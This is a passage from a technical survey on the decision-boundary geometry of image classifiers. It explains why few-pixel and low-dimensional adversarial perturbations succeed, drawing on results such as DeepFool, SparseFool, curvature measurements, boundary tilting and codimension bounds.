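At a fixed budget, success dropped significantly only when fewer than about 10% of the coordinates could change, which on ImageNet is about 15,000 colour values. The scaling could explain this, because an attack with ten times the L-infinity budget it needs on the whole image can still succeed with a tenth of the coordinates. The 10% figure therefore depends on the budgets, and networks are not necessarily safe below it. The success rates also include images that the network misclassified before the attack, about 27% on ImageNet,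 so they do not fall to zero when very few coordinates can change.

The formula fitted the L1 results less well. For L1, $1/q$ is zero, so the formula predicts that an attacker limited to a smaller support does not need a larger change. The smallest L1 change uses only the coordinate with the largest weight, so this prediction is nearly right only if the support contains a weight almost that large, which a large random support usually does but a small one may not. Godfrey and colleagues tried a correction that assumes normally distributed weights. On MNIST it worked fairly well for the smallest supports but overcorrected for larger ones. The poor fit matters for few-pixel changes because they also rely on the largest weights.

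The L-infinity scaling, extended to a handful of coordinates, gives a rough estimate of how poorly a random choice works. Suppose an attacker may set ten random colour values of an ImageNet picture to anything, which is an L-infinity budget of 1. By the formula, this is equivalent to changing all 150,528 values by at most 0.000066, about a sixtieth of one brightness level in an image file. Almost no photograph lies that close to a boundary, so an attack on ten random values should almost always fail.

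### The square-root law for random directions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, earlier studied a different random restriction, which allowed any combination of $m$ random directions in a $d$-dimensional space. These changes are not sparse, because a random direction generally involves every pixel. Comparing them with changes to random pixels shows which obstacles come from being limited to few dimensions and which come from being limited to few pixels.

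Let $r$ be the ordinary L2 distance from the image to the boundary. For a linear classifier, the distance within the random subspace is about

$$r_m \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\; r$$

The shortest path to a flat boundary runs along the weight vector. An attacker restricted to a subspace can use only the part of that vector that lies within the subspace. For a random subspace with $m$ of the $d$ dimensions, that part has, by symmetry, about $m/d$ of the vector's squared length, and therefore about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of its length. The attacker then has to move about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as far to reach the boundary.

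Along a single random direction in ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, the distance to the boundary is typically several hundred times $r$, which helps explain why random noise seldom changes a label. The distance falls to about 123 times $r$ when ten random directions can be combined, and to 10 times $r$ when the number of directions is 1% of the number of dimensions.

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues also bounds the error in this estimate. For a linear classifier with ten labels and a subspace of 250 dimensions, the true distance is between 0.85 and 1.22 times the estimate with a probability of at least 97.8%. The bounds are much wider for a subspace of only a few dimensions.

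For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the largest ball that touches the boundary at a given point without crossing it. They take the smallest such ball over all boundary points and both sides, and define the curvature $\kappa$ as 1 divided by its radius. The square-root law survives, with somewhat wider limits, if

$$\kappa\, r \leq \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\, \frac{m}{d}$$

where $\zeta$ is a factor that approaches 1 as $m$ grows. The condition becomes stricter as the subspace shrinks, because the attacker has to travel further and the boundary has more room to bend away. With five dimensions out of 784, the radius must be more than 784 times the distance from the image to the boundary.

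They compared the law with measurements on four trained networks, one for MNIST, one for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. For subspaces with 1% to 25% of the dimensions, the average distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. The results varied most on MNIST, where 1% of the dimensions is only about eight.

Random pixels behave differently from random directions if the weights are concentrated. Suppose one pixel out of 784 has all the weight and an attacker may use eight dimensions, about 1% of the total. Eight random directions always capture part of that pixel, and the distance to the boundary is typically about ten times $r$. Eight random pixels miss it about 99% of the time, and then changing them has no effect. If they include it, the distance is exactly $r$. Both methods capture the same share of the squared weight on average, but random directions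 capture close to that share nearly every time, while random pixels capture either all of the weight or none.

### The fooling rate of a subspace

The square-root law gives a distance for one image. To describe many images at once, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, define the fooling rate of a subspace $V$ for a classifier with two labels. It is the share of images in one decision region that an attacker can move into the other with a change that lies in $V$ and has L2 length at most $\varepsilon$.

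For a linear classifier, let $\alpha$ be the fraction of the weight vector's length that lies in the subspace. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can cross the boundary from any image within $\alpha\varepsilon$ of it, so the fooling rate is the fraction of images that lie that close. For a random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, $\alpha$ is about $\sqrt{k/d}$.

Dohmatob and colleagues illustrate this with data from a standard normal distribution and a boundary through its centre. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical data point has a length of about 100. A random subspace of 100 dimensions has an $\alpha$ of about 0.1, so an attacker with a budget of 10 can push any point within a distance of 1 from the boundary across it. About 68% of the points are that close. The attacker uses only 1% of the dimensions and moves each point by at most about a tenth of its length.

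A network has no fixed weights, but its gradient at an image takes their place. The gradient gives a first-order estimate, which is the change in margin that would follow if the network were linear around that image. Dividing the margin by the gradient's length gives an estimated distance to the boundary,

$$\rho(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\lVert \nabla m(x) \rVert}$$

Dohmatob and colleagues then need three assumptions to turn such estimates into a guarantee:

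- The subspace captures at least a share $\alpha$ of the gradient's length for all but a fraction $\delta$ of the images.
- The gradient has a length of at least $\beta$ for all but a fraction $\gamma$ of the images.
- The gradient changes smoothly, so that between any two points it differs by at most $L$ times the distance between them.

For budgets up to $\alpha\beta/L$, the average fooling rate is then at least

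$$P\left(\rho(x) \leq \frac{\alpha\varepsilon}{2}\right) - \delta - \gamma$$

Let $g$ be the length of the gradient. To first order, moving a distance $\varepsilon$ in the best direction within the subspace lowers the margin by at least $\alpha g \varepsilon$. Because the margin is smooth, curvature can reduce this drop by at most $L\varepsilon^2/2$, which is no more than half of $\alpha g \varepsilon$ as long as the budget stays within the limit. The margin therefore drops by at least $\alpha g \varepsilon / 2$, half the guaranteed drop in the linear case.

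The limit on the budget seriously restricts the theorem in small subspaces. As $\alpha$ shrinks, an attacker needs a larger budget to reach the boundary, but the largest budget the theorem covers gets smaller. The guarantee applies to an image only if $\rho(x) \leq \alpha^2 \beta / 2L$. In a random subspace $\alpha^2$ is about $k/d$, so this upper limit on $\rho(x)$ shrinks in proportion to the subspace's dimension $k$. The curvature condition of Fawzi and colleagues tightens in the same way.

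A second theorem suits networks of ReLU units, whose gradients can jump. It assumes that the gradient changes by at most $\theta$ within a radius $R$ of each image. For budgets up to $R$, the lower bound becomes $P(\rho(x) \leq (\alpha - \theta/\beta)\varepsilon) - \delta - \gamma$, provided that $\alpha$ exceeds $\theta/\beta$. If the gradient doesn't change, $\theta$ is zero and the threshold on $\rho(x)$ is $\alpha\varepsilon$, as in the linear case. A random subspace of very few dimensions has a small $\alpha$, so even slight changes in the gradient can violate the condition $\alpha > \theta/\beta$, and the theorem then gives no bound.

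Dohmatob and colleagues prove that wide ReLU networks meet the conditions when their inner weights are random, and that two-layer networks do so when training barely moves the weights from their starting values. They do not prove this for fully trained networks, but in their experiments the measured fooling rates stayed above the predicted lower bounds for a trained network that distinguished the digits 0 and 8 and for a larger one on CIFAR-10. The theory covers only two labels. It also lets pixels take any value, so it does not show that the altered points are valid images.

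Subspaces chosen with knowledge of the network can do much better than random ones. If the gradients at many images point in similar directions, a low-dimensional subspace built from the most common directions captures a large share of most gradients. When Dohmatob and colleagues examined 1,000 gradients, one direction stood out, and the fooling rate along it rose rapidly with the budget.

### Concentrated and even weights

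Two classifiers can have decision boundaries at the same L2 distance from an image but differ greatly in how many pixels an attacker has to change. Suppose a digit-sized image has 784 mid-grey pixels, each with a value of 0.5, and both classifiers have a margin of 0.4. One classifier gives a single pixel a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. The other gives every pixel a weight of 1/28, so both weight vectors have an L2 length of 1.

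| | All weight on one pixel | Weight spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance to the boundary | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| L-infinity distance | 0.4 | 0.014 |
| Typical L2 distance using 23 random directions | about 2.3 | about 2.3 |
| Minimum pixel count | 1 | 23 |
| Random 23-pixel supports that succeed | 2.9% | 100% |

With even weights, each pixel can lower the margin by at most about 0.018, so crossing the boundary takes 23 pixels, and any 23 are enough. With all the weight on one pixel, changing that pixel is enough, but 23 random pixels usually miss it. The square-root law gives the same result for both classifiers because it depends only on the L2 length of the weights.

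Researchers who study spam and malware detection have long been interested in this difference, since an attacker there may want to change as few words or program features as possible. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes a measure called hardness of evasion and links it to how evenly a linear classifier spreads its weights. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) defines the evenness of $n$ weights as

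$$E = \frac{\lVert w \rVert_1}{n \lVert w \rVert_\infty}$$

which is 1 when all the weights are the same size and $1/n$ when only one is not zero. The five-pixel classifier has an evenness of 0.43. If its five effects had the same total of 2.89 but were all equal, the minimum pixel count would rise from two to four.

Training can encourage even weights by penalising the largest one. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) used such a penalty to make a detector of Android malware harder to evade. But judging by the L-infinity row of the table, even weights also let an attacker cross the boundary with a much fainter change to every pixel. In the experiments in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, classifiers trained with a penalty on the largest weight held up best against sparse attacks, while ordinary ones held up better against attacks that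 changed many features slightly.

The minimum pixel count depends on the largest effects, whereas the average result of a random support depends on the mean effect. In the five-pixel example the mean is 0.578, so it takes at least four random pixels to lower the margin by more than 2 on average. The gap between chosen and random pixels widens in larger images. Suppose pixels 1 and 2 belong to an image of 784 pixels, and the effects of the other 782 total the remaining 0.39. The minimum pixel count is still two, and a successful support must still contain both of these pixels, which only one of the 306,936 possible pairs does. A random support of 78 pixels, a tenth of the image, succeeds about 1% of the time, and an even chance of success requires 555 random pixels.

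## The measured shape of the boundary around natural images

The results for flat boundaries apply to a neural network only where its boundary is nearly flat. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions, too many to draw the boundary around it, but anyone with a copy of the network can calculate its logits and gradient at any point in image space. Researchers have used these to estimate how far away the boundary is, how sharply it bends and which labels lie behind it. Most of these measurements use L2 distance and changes spread over the whole image. A one-pixel change can be several times longer than these changes, and the flat approximation is much less accurate over that distance.

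### Finding the nearest crossing

The shortest path to a flat boundary runs along the weight vector, and its length is the margin divided by the length of the weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply this formula to a network repeatedly. Their method treats the network as linear around the current image $x_i$, with the gradient of the margin in place of the weights, and takes the step that would then reach the boundary:

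$$r_i = -\frac{m(x_i)}{\lVert \nabla m(x_i) \rVert^2}\, \nabla m(x_i)$$

DeepFool recalculates the gradient at the new point and steps again until the label changes. With more than two labels, it repeats the calculation for every other label at each step and moves toward the one whose linear boundary is nearest. The steps often end almost exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool lengthens the total change by 2% to move the image across.

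Suppose the margin is 1 and the gradient has length 4. DeepFool's first step then has length 0.25, which would bring the margin to zero if the network were linear. If the margin is still 0.1 and the gradient there has length 2, the second step has length 0.05, and the image has moved by at most 0.3 in total. DeepFool typically needed fewer than three steps, which suggests that the networks were close to linear over the distances it covered.

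Those distances were short, especially for large photographs. The table gives the average L2 length of the change as a share of the image's L2 length.

| Images | Network | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 20% |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 2.3% |
| ImageNet | CaffeNet | 0.27% |
| ImageNet | GoogLeNet | 0.19% |

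DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the shortest change, so, like any attack that looks for a small change, it gives an upper limit on the true distance (*Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026). An older method by Szegedy and colleagues gave distances 4% to 30% longer than DeepFool's on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and took at least 30 times as long to run.

### Larger neighbourhoods and whole regions

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, looked beyond the nearest boundary crossing by moving away from an image along random orthogonal directions and checking the label at regular intervals. They used 1,000 directions on CIFAR-10 and 784 on MNIST, where they followed each direction both ways, for 1,568 searches per image. The intervals were about 0.43 in L2 distance on CIFAR-10 and 0.56 on MNIST, so a search could miss a thin misclassified region.

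Researchers compared ordinary images with adversarial ones that an L2 attack had placed just across the boundary. From the adversarial images, a small movement in nearly every direction restored the original label. The boundary must therefore curve around these images, because if moving in one direction crosses a flat boundary, moving in the opposite direction does not.

A defence called region classification depends on the same effect. It labels many random points close to an image and takes the most common one. On adversarial images from the L2 attack, it recovered the correct label for 95% of MNIST digits and 71% of CIFAR-10 photographs. He and colleagues then designed an attack, OptMargin, that pushes images far enough past the boundary to defeat this defence, cutting those figures to 1% and 5%. The wider surroundings of the OptMargin images still looked unusual enough that, on MNIST,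 a separate network given only the boundary distances and neighbouring labels could distinguish them from unaltered digits with 90.4% accuracy.

The distance to the boundary along random directions is a poor guide to the distance to its nearest point. He and colleagues also tested networks after adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated as it trains. Along random directions, this training moved the boundary closer to MNIST digits and farther from CIFAR-10 photographs. But the average length of the L2 attack's changes increased on both datasets, from 2.0 to 2.5 on MNIST and from 0.18 to 0.83 on CIFAR-10.

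Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, asked whether a continuous path could join two images with the same label without leaving that label's decision region. Their program first tried a path through the midpoint of the two images. If the midpoint had the wrong label, the program moved it back into the region with the smallest change it could find, then repeated the process on each half of the path.

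They ran the program on CaffeNet with 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two ordinary photographs, a photograph and an altered photograph from another class, and a photograph and altered static. In the last two kinds, they had altered the second image until the network gave it the same label as the first. The program found a path every time. For example, a path of images all labelled "puma" could join an adversarial example with that label to photographs of real pumas. The program checked only sample points along each path, so the result is strong evidence that the regions are connected, but not a proof.

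Connected regions can still have complicated shapes. When Fawzi and colleagues blended two randomly chosen images from one region, the blend stayed in the region about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually left it. In a linear classifier, every such blend would keep its label because the regions are convex. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar result for correctly classified photographs of ships, where 89% of the straight lines between them stayed in the "ship" region. It concludes that linear approximations of the boundary are inadequate, but also reports that following the gradient from an image often gave an accurate estimate of the distance to the boundary. The two findings are compatible because lines between photographs cover far more of image space than the path from an image to the nearest boundary.

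### Curvature at the crossing point

To measure curvature, take the point $z$ where the shortest path from the image meets the boundary, and choose a direction $v$ along the boundary. The path and $v$ together define a plane, and the boundary cuts this plane in a curve. The curvature in direction $v$ is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at $z$. Fawzi and colleagues calculate it as

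$$\kappa(z, v) = \frac{v^{T} H v}{\lVert v \rVert^2\, \lVert \nabla F(z) \rVert}$$

where $F$ is the difference between the two tied logits and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. The numerator measures how much $F$ bends in direction $v$. Dividing by the length of the gradient accounts for steepness, since the same bend displaces the boundary less where $F$ is steep.

A boundary in $n$ dimensions has $n-1$ principal curvatures, so there are 3,071 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each measures how much the boundary curves in one of a set of perpendicular directions, ordered from the most positive curvature to the most negative. Fawzi and colleagues calculated them for two CIFAR-10 networks near 1,000 images. The great majority were close to zero, so the boundary was almost flat in most directions. In the few directions where it curved noticeably, it curved away from the image more often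 than around it.

The boundary curves the opposite way when seen from an adversarial image just across it, which is consistent with what He and colleagues found. The sign of the average curvature was enough to identify 97% of the original images and 96% of the adversarial images on one network, and 94% and 93% on the other.

The boundary curved in similar directions near different images. Fawzi and colleagues took the most curved directions at 100 training images and extracted the 200 directions that best represented them all. At images they had not used, the boundary was also far more curved along the leading shared directions than along random ones. They then measured how much of various changes lay within the subspace that the 200 directions span.

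| Type of change | Share of its length in the subspace |
|---|---|
| Adversarial (L2) | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Random | 0.25 |
| Difference between two photographs | 0.09 to 0.10 |

The figure for random changes is what chance would give, since $\sqrt{200/3072}$ is about 0.25. Adversarial changes therefore point towards the curved directions much more than random changes do. A boundary can be flat in nearly all directions and still be curved in the ones an attacker uses. The most curved of the shared directions were small striped patterns confined to one part of the image. A change to a single pixel is also localized, so it may partly follow such directions.

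Curvature also helps explain universal perturbations, single changes that alter a network's label on most images. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) compares a flat model of the boundary with a curved one. The curved model accounts for the short universal perturbations that fool networks, while the flat model allows them to be much longer.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) argue that several earlier curvature formulas contained errors. They checked their own formula on simple surfaces with known curvature, then measured distance and curvature around 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs, ten from each class. For each photograph they looked for the shortest change that crossed the boundary, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on until they had 50 directions. They also picked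 100 random mixtures of these directions and located the boundary along each by binary search.

The distance to the boundary grew slowly with the number of directions mixed, and most of the growth came from the first few. Adversarial examples near these photographs therefore occupy a broad region, not the isolated pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested. The result excludes mixtures that led to invalid pixel values, up to 60% of them on the normally trained network.

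Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature at 50 boundary points. The curvature was more extreme in subspaces built from adversarial directions than in random ones. In normally trained networks, the boundary near an image again tended to curve away from the image. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. They found the same patterns in different network architectures.

To show the boundary's shape, they drew two-dimensional cross-sections. Each was a plane through a photograph, spanned by two chosen directions and coloured by the network's label at each point. Such a plane preserves distances, whereas the more common method of projecting many dimensions onto a page can put distant points on top of one another. In some cross-sections the boundary ran smoothly from one adversarial direction to the other, while in a smaller number it was much further from the photograph between the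 two directions.

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimates the amount of boundary by sampling random points and using a fast attack to see how many lie within a small distance of it. Convolutional networks with less boundary tended to be more accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. This measures how complicated the boundary is as a whole, but not how far a particular image is from it.

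### SparseFool: using flatness to choose pixels

Modas and colleagues designed SparseFool around the finding that the boundary near an image is nearly flat. It works in four steps:

1. Run DeepFool from the current image to find a point $x_B$ on or just beyond the boundary. This alters nearly every pixel slightly and serves only to locate the boundary.
2. Calculate the direction perpendicular to the boundary at $x_B$, which is the gradient of the new label's logit minus the gradient of the original label's logit. The flat surface through $x_B$ at right angles to this direction, called $w$, now stands in for the boundary.
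3. Go back to the current image and look for a valid image on the flat surface with as small an L1 change as possible. Take the coordinate with the largest entry in $w$, ignoring its sign, and change it by the amount needed to reach the surface. If that exceeds the valid range, stop at the limit and continue with the next largest.
4. Run the network on the result. If the label is still the original one, repeat from step 1 with the new image.

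In the five-pixel example of the previous section, step 3 would turn pixel 1 black, which almost reaches the boundary, and then brighten pixel 2 just enough to reach it. Step 3 can change more pixels than the exact linear count because it ranks coordinates by weight without considering how far each can move.

If the boundary were flat all the way, one round would be enough. Modas and colleagues expected this, but in many cases the first round failed because the large pixel changes moved the image to where the boundary had curved away. They therefore repeated the rounds and aimed beyond the boundary by replacing $x_B$ with $x + \lambda(x_B - x)$ for some $\lambda$ of at least 1. With a larger $\lambda$, the method needs fewer rounds but changes more pixels. They used $\lambda = 1$ on MNIST and $\lambda = 3$ on CIFAR-10.

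In their 2019 paper, Modas and colleagues used SparseFool to change the label of at least 99.9% of images on each normally trained network. The next table compares SparseFool with the search by Su and colleagues, which Modas and colleagues ran with an increasing number of pixels until it succeeded. They ran that search on only 100 images because it took so much computation.

| Images and network | SparseFool: median pixels changed | Time per image | Search by Su and colleagues: median pixels changed | Time per image |
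|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 13 | 0.14 s | 74 | 310 s |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 11 | 0.34 s | 1 to 2 | 103 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13 | 0.69 s | 2 | 167 s |

On CIFAR-10, SparseFool was hundreds of times faster but changed more than six times as many pixels as necessary. Modas and colleagues explain that its solutions are often suboptimal unless the image is very close to the boundary, where the linear approximation is more accurate.

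SparseFool was also fast enough for ImageNet, where it changed the label of all 4,000 test images on four networks. It altered a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels, depending on the network, and took 5 to 10 seconds per image. Changing a similar number of randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255 changed the label only 10% to 18% of the time on the same networks. The flat approximation was thus much better than chance at choosing pixels, though it did not find the smallest set.

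Another of their experiments suggests how far the approximation holds. For 100 ImageNet images, they let each colour value change by at most $\delta$ on the 0–255 scale. Raising $\delta$ beyond about 25 hardly reduced the number of altered pixels. If the boundary were flat, letting each value move several times as far should have reduced that number considerably.

### A full change to one pixel

Let $g$ be the part of the margin's gradient that belongs to one pixel, and let $v$ be the change to its $C$ colour values, where $C$ is 3 for a colour pixel and 1 for a grey one. The first-order estimate is that the margin will change by $g \cdot v$. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, from November 2026, bounds the error of this estimate. If $\Delta m$ is the true change in the margin, then

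$$\left| \Delta m - g \cdot v \right| \leq \frac{\lambda C}{2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is not SparseFool's setting but a measure of curvature: the fastest rate at which $g$ can change as the pixel's colour changes.

To prove this, we move the pixel gradually from its old colour to its new one. After a fraction $t$ of the way, $g$ has changed by at most $\lambda t \lVert v \rVert$, so the estimated slope along the path is wrong by at most $\lambda t \lVert v \rVert^2$. From $t = 0$ to $t = 1$, these errors add up to at most $\lambda \lVert v \rVert^2 / 2$. No colour value can change by more than 1, so $\lVert v \rVert^2$ is at most $C$.

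The estimate grows in proportion to the size of the change, but the possible error grows with the square of that size. If a greyscale pixel has a $g$ of −0.4 and a $\lambda$ of 1, brightening it by 0.01 should lower the margin by 0.004, with an error of at most 0.00005. Turning it from black to white should lower the margin by 0.4, but the error could be as large as 0.5, so the margin might rise.

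The bound guarantees that a pixel's best predicted change will lower the margin only if the predicted drop exceeds $\lambda C/2$. The paper does not estimate $\lambda$ for real networks, and the gradient of a ReLU network can jump, in which case no finite $\lambda$ holds. The paper therefore tests the predictions on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. Each test starts from an image that already contains the full budget of altered pixels but is still classified correctly. For each remaining pixel, it changes the colour values to the extremes that the gradient predicts will lower the margin most, then compares the predicted change in margin with the true one.

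| Networks | Correlation between predicted and true change |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained to resist faint changes (nine) | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training (one) | −0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, trained to resist few-pixel changes (two) | −0.29 and −0.13 |
| ImageNet (five) | −0.21 to 0.04 |

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the predicted and true changes, and 0 would mean none. Even the highest correlation here, 0.28, means the predictions account for only about 8% of the variation in the true changes. But the test included only images that had survived almost 1,000 steps of the search. These images may be harder than average, and the figures do not describe the gradient at an unmodified photograph.

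The pixels with the largest predicted effects fell especially far short of the predictions. The next table gives the average change in margin for the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted drops, in four networks trained to resist faint changes.

| Network | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity changes | −0.461 | −0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 changes | −0.564 | −0.110 |
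| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | −0.074 | +0.020 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | −0.079 | +0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the top pixels lowered the margin, but by at most a fifth of the predicted amount. On the ImageNet networks, it raised the margin on average, which would make the attack harder.

The gradient's sign was more useful than its size. A colour pixel has eight extreme colours, with red, green and blue each at 0 or 1. The gradient's signs picked the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist faint changes, and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Choosing a colour requires only three signs at one pixel, whereas choosing a pixel requires comparing uncertain estimates for all pixels. Still, the signs usually missed the best colour, and on the two networks trained to resist few-pixel changes they did no better than guessing.

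The gradient often predicted the effect of restoring an altered pixel to its original colour better than the effect of altering a new pixel. On the four ImageNet networks trained to resist faint changes, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for restoring pixels and 0.06 to 0.12 for altering new ones.

### Why a flat boundary doesn't make one pixel predictable

The low correlations are compatible with a nearly flat boundary, partly because the measurements cover different distances. He and colleagues' L2 attack on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network crossed the boundary after an average distance of 0.18. Changing all three colour values of one pixel to their farther extremes moves the image by 0.87 to 1.73, about five to ten times as far. A gently curved surface departs from a flat one roughly in proportion to the square of the distance, so curvature that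 has little effect at 0.18 can have 25 to 90 times as much effect over the full pixel change.

Curvature measurements describe the surface where the margin is zero, not how the margin changes on the way there. Suppose the margin is $0.5 - a^2$, where $a$ is the brightness of one grey pixel and the other pixels have no effect. The boundary is flat, since it consists of all images in which $a$ is about 0.71. But when the pixel is black, the gradient is zero, so the first-order estimate of the effect of brightening it is zero. Turning it white lowers the margin from 0.5 to −0.5. Here $\lambda$ is 2 and $C$ is 1, so the error of 1 is the largest the bound allows.

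The bending seems to occur mostly within each pixel's own range, with little interaction between pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also measured the effects of altering one new pixel, restoring another, and doing both at once. The sum of the two separate effects correlated with the combined effect at 0.95 to 1.00 on all 17 networks. Each test exchanged only one pixel for another, so the results do not show that the effects of dozens of changes add up equally well.

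If the effects of separate pixels added up exactly, the sorting rule for linear classifiers would still work on a network with two labels. Its proof requires only that each pixel's effect be independent of the others. The effect need not be proportional to the change in brightness, so one could measure each pixel's largest effect by running the network instead of calculating it from the gradient. CornerSearch does something close to this. That may be why, in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 test, it changed far fewer pixels than SparseFool, which chooses pixels by the gradient.

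## Why training leaves the boundary close to natural images

Training adjusts a network's weights until it labels the training images correctly. Natural images lie on or near what researchers call the data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the image space around it. Shifting the cat in a photograph slightly to the left moves the photograph along this surface, while adding static moves it off. Ordinary training only corrects the network's labels on the surface, so the boundary can pass close to the surface on either side.

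Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how thin this set is. By one method, the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 dimensions out of 3,072. They also sampled images that a normally trained network confidently puts in that class, starting from random static and following the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%. A different measure, based on spread, gave about 10 dimensions for the photographs and about 3,060 for these samples. Each search stopped as soon as the network was confident, so the high figure mainly reflects how much of the box lies near the region where the network is confident. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions better resisted faint changes to every pixel.

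Even if the data manifold is thin, the boundary need not pass close to natural images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a proof that adversarial examples are avoidable if the images of each class are concentrated enough. An explanation therefore also has to cover why training puts the boundary where it does. The accounts below mostly concern faint changes to the whole image, and some apply better than others to changes of only a few pixels.

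### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, start with a flat boundary that leans along directions in which the data hardly vary. Two grey pixels are enough to see the effect. Suppose pixel A is about 0.3 in one class and 0.7 in the other, while pixel B is nearly black in both. The natural boundary is the vertical line where A equals 0.5. Leaning this line about its lower end gives images of the first class the margin

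$$m = 0.5 - a - t\,b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two pixel values and $t$ is the amount of tilt. As long as $b$ is 0, the tilt has no effect on any label. But it brings the boundary closer to the image (0.3, 0).

| Tilt $t$ | Angle | L2 distance to the boundary | Change to B alone that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.20 | none |
| 0.25 | 14° | 0.19 | above 0.8 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.14 | above 0.2 |
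| 10 | 84° | 0.02 | above 0.02 |

Tilting the boundary by 14 degrees barely changes the L2 distance, but changing pixel B alone is then enough to cross the boundary. A classifier can therefore be vulnerable to few-pixel changes while the boundary is still far from the data in L2 distance.

For the general case, Tanay and Griffin compare a linear boundary with the one halfway between the average images of the two classes. If the boundary passes through the midpoint of the averages, its distance from either average is proportional to $\cos\delta$, where the tilt $\delta$ is the angle between the two boundaries. If the data follow a normal distribution and vary a thousand times less along the direction of tilt than across the boundary, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data. The same increase cuts the distance to about a sixth when the boundary passes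 through the midpoint.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. A few hard training images may differ from the rest only by tiny amounts in pixels like B, and a classifier can use those differences to classify them correctly. This takes large weights, which regularisation discourages by penalising the length of the weight vector. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at seven levels of regularisation. The angle $\delta$ was about 4 degrees at the strongest level and 83 degrees at the weakest, and test error was lowest at an intermediate level. At the weakest levels, the classifiers made almost no mistakes on the training digits but more on new ones, and the changes that fooled them looked like faint static, as they do for deep networks.

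Another experiment by Tanay and Griffin comes close to the few-pixel case. Before training, they divided each pixel by its typical variation, a common step that greatly magnifies pixels near the edge of the picture, where digits rarely reach. The resulting classifier misread only 1.2% of new digits, but its boundary leaned by about 86 degrees and a few edge pixels dominated its weights. Changing pixels outside the digit could change its label. They measured these changes by L2 distance and did not count pixels, but such concentrated weights make a linear classifier's minimum pixel count low.

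Tanay and Griffin's explanation is weakest in the step from linear classifiers to deep networks. They suggest that deep networks overfit through a curved equivalent of tilting, but they have no proof, and they acknowledge that nobody knew how to regularise a deep network well enough to remove the effect. Even for their linear classifiers, the usual regularisation penalty stopped helping once they had rescaled the pixels.

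### Codimension

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Khoury and Hadfield-Menell emphasize how many directions lead off the data manifold. They define the codimension of a $k$-dimensional manifold in a $d$-dimensional space as $d-k$. A sheet of paper in a room has codimension 1. If a CIFAR-10 class has 20 dimensions, its codimension is about 3,050.

A classifier that resists all L2 changes up to a length $\varepsilon$ must be right throughout a tube around the manifold, which contains every point within $\varepsilon$ of it. Training supplies only a finite set $X$ of points on the manifold itself. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees the correct label within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each training point. Their theorem limits how much of the tube's volume those balls can cover:

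$$\frac{\text{volume of the balls}}{\text{volume of the tube}} \leq \frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}} \cdot \frac{|X|\,\varepsilon^k}{S}$$

Here $V_j$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $j$ dimensions, $|X|$ is the number of training points, and $S$ is the size of the manifold (its length, area or higher-dimensional volume). The tube must be thin enough not to overlap itself. For a fixed number of training points, the covered share tends to zero as the codimension grows.

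The proof compares the total volume of the balls with the volume of the tube. The balls' total volume is at most that of $|X|$ separate balls in $d$ dimensions. The tube's volume is at least the size of the manifold multiplied by the volume of a ball in $d-k$ dimensions, because from each point on the manifold one can move up to $\varepsilon$ in any perpendicular direction. Dividing the upper limit by the lower limit gives the bound.

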